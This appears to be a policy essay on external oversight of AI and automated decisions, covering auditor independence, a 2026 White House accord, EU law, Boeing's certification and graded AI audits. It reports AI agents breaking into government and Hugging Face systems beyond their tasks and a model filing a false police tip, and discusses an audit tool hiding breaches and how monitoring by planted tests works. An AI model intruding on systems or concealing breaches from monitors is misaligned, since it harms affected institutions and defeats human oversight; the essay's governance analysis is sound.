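A breach has consequences only if every part of the arrangement works, so one weak part can let most breaches go unpenalised. If each of the five parts works 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 33% of breaches lead to a penalty. If four work 80% of the time and the fifth only 10%, about 4% do. At $5 a case, reviewing every application would cost the bank about $18 million a year. With a 33% chance of a penalty, the penalty must exceed about $56 million to outweigh the saving from dropping the reviews. If the bank writes its own evidence and the chance is close to zero, hardly any penalty is large enough.

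### What publication, internal audit and appeals leave out

Transparency gives outsiders information but no power to act on it, and whoever publishes it usually chooses what to include. A bank could publish its cut-off score and refusal rate every week while its reviewers approved refusals without reading them.

Internal auditors can check what the published figures are based on. Governance Authority's glossary entry *Internal Audit Function* defines them as an independent group within an organisation that works on the organisation's behalf, unlike an external auditor. They often know the bank's software better than an outside reviewer would. They can warn the board about a manager who ignores a limit, but they are much less useful when the board itself wants to ignore it.

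An appeal lets an outsider contest a decision, but usually only one at a time. If a model wrongly refuses 200 people in the same district, each sees only their own letter and has no reason to suspect a pattern. Appeals are still valuable as evidence, and a court that hears one may settle a question for a whole industry.

### Why the reviewer has to come from outside

The cost pressure described earlier gives firms a reason to drop reviews that mostly benefit other people, even reviews they sincerely promised to keep. If an outside inspector holds all forty banks to the same limit, none of them can gain by quietly breaking it, so some banks might welcome the inspector.

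The same pressure then affects the inspectors. A bank that chooses its own auditor may prefer one who charges little and finds nothing. An auditor makes this complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and argues for rules to stop firms that don't do the work properly from undercutting those that do. The auditor stands to gain from such rules, but good experimental evidence supports the complaint.

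In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. The auditors became far less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less, even though the emissions limit was the same for both groups. Smoke is easier to measure than an AI model's behaviour, so the same reform might work less well for AI, but the experiment is strong evidence that a reviewer's findings depend on who hires the reviewer.

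### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is the "morally binding" commitment mentioned in the previous section. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
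- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The agreement's language is weaker than "commitment" suggests. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies "should" establish the four layers, and the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Nobody could prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The pledge about hacking is easier to check, because an agent that breaks into a government website plainly violates it.

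The accord is weakest on who reviews the companies and what happens if they break it. Each company picks its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The four layers don't require a company to wait for an audit before releasing a model, or guarantee the auditor access to particular records. The accord also specifies no penalty. Görgen notes that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement, without naming any.

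The companies still face some outside pressure. At the signing, Trump promised to name an overseer and suggested a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls "nonbinding". Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the date. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so the companies will hire their auditors before agreeing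 on what the auditors should measure.

The task force is also an imperfect reviewer because the president can dismiss its chair, the Director of National Intelligence. Companies cannot remove the chair, which is an advantage, but the arrangement offers little protection if a president and a leading AI company work together.

Courts may supply some of the missing consequences. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes litigation as a growing business risk for the companies, and OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball also notes that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off a list of agencies that would deal with misuse. The commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a broken public promise could still have legal consequences if the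 commission were willing to pursue it.

Several signatories described the accord as a beginning, and its text allows for later legislation. The accord may help a conscientious board discover problems that managers would rather hide. Basu (2026) fairly describes it as "deliberately light-touch" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

A stricter alternative failed in the Senate on the same day. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and the Republican Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting, according to Warner's office as reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). The bill would have required safety testing before companies release new models, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in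 Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that wider talks between the parties had also stalled by then.

Another of Warner's bills specifies a penalty for noncompliance. The Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's parameters at least 21 days before release, and those that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The requirement is precise and applies before release, but the minimum fine is small, equal to 1% of daily revenue for a model that earns $10 million a day.

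### Two late disclosures

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox. Days later the company published its procedure for reporting incidents and a list of incidents that omitted this one. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

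For at least a month, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. After finding out, it took between ten days and six weeks to tell the people affected. Throughout this time, Australian officials had no warning from OpenAI that might have led them to close the weakness or look for other damage. It was fortunate that the outcome was minor, because nobody in Australia could have responded faster to a serious breach they had not heard about.

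A reporting deadline would shorten only the time between noticing an incident and reporting it. European data protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities after it becomes aware of a personal data breach. To shorten the time before an incident is noticed, someone outside the organisation has to be able to look for it. Görgen reports that OpenAI also failed to notice its agents' intrusions into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions.

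Anthropic had a similar delay. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". If a detective had believed the tip, police could have questioned an innocent person before Anthropic knew about the mistake and could explain it.

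Neither case did much harm, and both companies eventually disclosed what had happened. But even an honest company may not notice its own incidents, so a reviewer who depends on the company to report them will learn of them late or never.

### Boeing's inspectors

A reviewer with strong legal powers can lose them in practice by delegating the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft, and the agency could not easily hire enough people to replace them. Flying became extremely safe under this system, but the system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

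Boeing gave the aircraft software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor readings were wrong and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by a US House committee, found that Boeing feared presenting MCAS as a new function would bring closer examination and more pilot training. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to play it down. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a fault within four seconds, and did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA reported possible undue pressure.

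The FAA had detailed safety rules and the power to ground the aircraft. By the five tests, its weaknesses were the evidence, which Boeing produced, and the reviewers, whose salaries and promotions depended on Boeing. The agency also made its own mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

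Congress tightened the system in 2020, partly by giving the FAA a say in which employees represent it. The agency also took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it began returning some of this work to Boeing, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This is a sensible way to delegate because the FAA's inspectors keep up their skills and the agency can compare their findings with Boeing's.

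### European law on oversight and automated decisions

The European Union's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. A bank that uses such a system must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

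Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An inspector can easily check this by asking for two names and two records. Separate verification matters as much as having two reviewers, because reviewers who share a summary can make similar mistakes. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate. The rule may therefore not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest, and it never applies to loan decisions.

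Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act to move the article's start date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The supplier of a credit model will assess its own compliance before selling it. Public authorities can later inspect the records and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A bank using the model cannot dismiss these authorities, but they will usually review the model only after it has been used to decide loans for some time.

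The Act's rules for the most capable general models are further along. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand access to such a model, appoint independent experts to examine it and fine its developer. If the Commission uses these powers, AI companies that signed the White House accord and sell their models in Europe will face a reviewer they did not choose.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires the decision or the person has explicitly consented, but in those cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

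The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case arose after a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. It also refused to explain how it had weighted the applicant's data, which it considered a trade secret. Under SCHUFA's reading, a bank could have avoided the restriction by having an employee sign each refusal. The applicant would then have had no way to get an explanation, since the agency would not owe one and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

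The judges considered what determines the outcome in practice rather than formal titles, which makes nominal review a weaker defence. Companies can still produce credit scores, but a company whose score is decisive must now qualify for an exception and provide the safeguards. The judges didn't set a numerical threshold for "strongly", but a regulator could test whether different scores change loan officers' decisions, with an experiment like the one on college admissions.

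Data protection authorities are independent of the companies they supervise, can order a company to stop processing data and can impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The main weakness is that review is slow. The SCHUFA judgment came more than five years after Article 22 took effect. The protection may also shrink, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

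### Graded audits of AI companies

A company that says it has an external auditor may mean a two-week visit or permanent access to its internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make the difference clear. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify a company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

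The period an audit covers matters because breaches can be brief. If auditors are present for two weeks a year, a breach that lasts one day has about a 4% chance of happening while they are there. They can catch breaches in the other fifty weeks only if they have reliable records of that time. Grading also helps when auditors see secrets they cannot publish, as METR did at Anthropic, because readers could at least learn from a recognised grade how much access the auditors had when they reached their published findings.

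These levels are still a proposal. The White House accord does not require any of them, so a company could hire an auditor by 31 December and give it very little access. Someone would also need to check the auditor's grade. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells auditing services, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. One answer is a public body that licenses auditors, repeats a sample of their work and can withdraw their licences. This body could also assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fund that the companies pay into, as in Gujarat. AI companies would probably object that few people have the necessary skills. They may be right for now, but that is a reason to train more auditors.

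### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always remain in control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

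The list includes several of the right subjects, but there is no agreed text to test. "Humans must remain in control" is too vague for anyone to prove it was breached. A commitment to notify an affected government within 72 hours of discovering an intrusion would be much better, and the Medicare case is an obvious argument for it. Disclosure may also be the easiest part to negotiate. Rugaber and colleagues report that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But they also report that Trump ruled out support for "guardrails" on the day of the accord, so the United States seems unlikely to agree to anything stricter for now.

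Countries would have to decide who checks a government. Companies answer to national regulators, but no regulator can fine a G20 member, and the group's declarations are not legally binding. Nuclear treaties deal with this partly through international inspectors, whose job is easier because the plants they look for are large and unusual.

A British law could create a reviewer sooner than an international agreement could, at least for companies operating in Britain. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the international negotiations fail or produce only principles, Britain will have waited without gaining an enforceable limit.

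### Objections to outside review

Regulators can come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call capture. The House investigation found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In AI, the companies may write the rules themselves. Görgen describes plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a standards body that would, among other things, define how companies report incidents. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter that grew out of climate policy, asks standards bodies to publish their funding, stop any one interest from dominating and keep industry from choosing other groups' representatives. Such rules make capture more visible and perhaps rarer, but they cannot rule it out, so it helps if courts, journalists and independent researchers can also find breaches, as Transluce did.

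Review can also turn into box-ticking. If the limit requires an employee to open every file before a refusal, an auditor may count opened files while employees glance at each for ten seconds. Precise rules make this more likely, which is a drawback of the first test. The auditor can also test results with planted applications, as described earlier. The bank must not know which applications are planted, and the auditor should change them often.

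Delay is a stronger objection to advance approval than to later audits. Patients have died because drug approval delayed useful medicines, and a bank that needed a regulator's consent for each loan would lose customers. Most loans can be reviewed afterwards instead. If 1% of refusals break the rules, an auditor who checks 300 refusals at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. At 20 minutes a file, the audit takes 100 hours regardless of how many loans the bank makes, and no applicant has to wait. Governments can reserve advance approval for irreversible acts and set deadlines for both the reviewer and the company.

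Companies and armies have secrets that an outsider could leak or lose. This is a good reason to control how reviewers see evidence, but not to withhold it from everyone. In a 2025 case involving the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may know. For AI models, reviewers could work on the developer's computers so that no extra copy of the parameters exists. Each person with access is still another possible target for spies, and a very strict reviewer might reasonably accept seeing less.

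Reviewers will increasingly need AI because nobody can read a billion agent actions a month. An auditor who uses Claude to examine Claude's records may miss whatever Claude misses. Using another company's model would help less than expected, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A hidden loyalty in the auditor's tool would be worse, because the tool could then conceal a breach on purpose. The auditor should therefore test the tool with planted breaches and have people read a random sample of records that the tool did not select. Planted breaches reveal little about kinds of misconduct that nobody has imagined. The random sample can catch some of these, but it will usually miss rare breaches.

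Finally, a reviewer with enough power could become the dominant actor. Suppose one agency can block any lending model at forty banks that each handle 10,000 applications a day. A single decision by that agency affects 400,000 applicants a day, forty times as many as a decision by any one bank. The agency could use its veto to bargain, even if it had no power to choose who gets a loan. Its head might tell a bank that approval would come faster if the bank stopped lending to an opposition newspaper.

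Warner's proposal for advance access raises the same concern at a higher level. If every developer had to give the NSA its newest model three weeks before release, part of the executive would hold all the strongest American models at once. That might be the best way to find security flaws, but it would bring a president closer to the exclusive access that several researchers fear. In a safer version, the NSA would test each model on the developer's computers, delete its own working files afterwards and let inspectors who report to Congress confirm that it had done so.

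Limits on the reviewer can meet the same five tests. The agency supervising the forty banks could be allowed to block a model only for breaking a published rule, and it could be required to give written reasons and keep a record it could not alter. A court could hear a bank's challenge within days and overturn the decision. This does not require an endless chain of reviewers, because the banks, the agency and the court can each check one of the others without any of them controlling the whole system.
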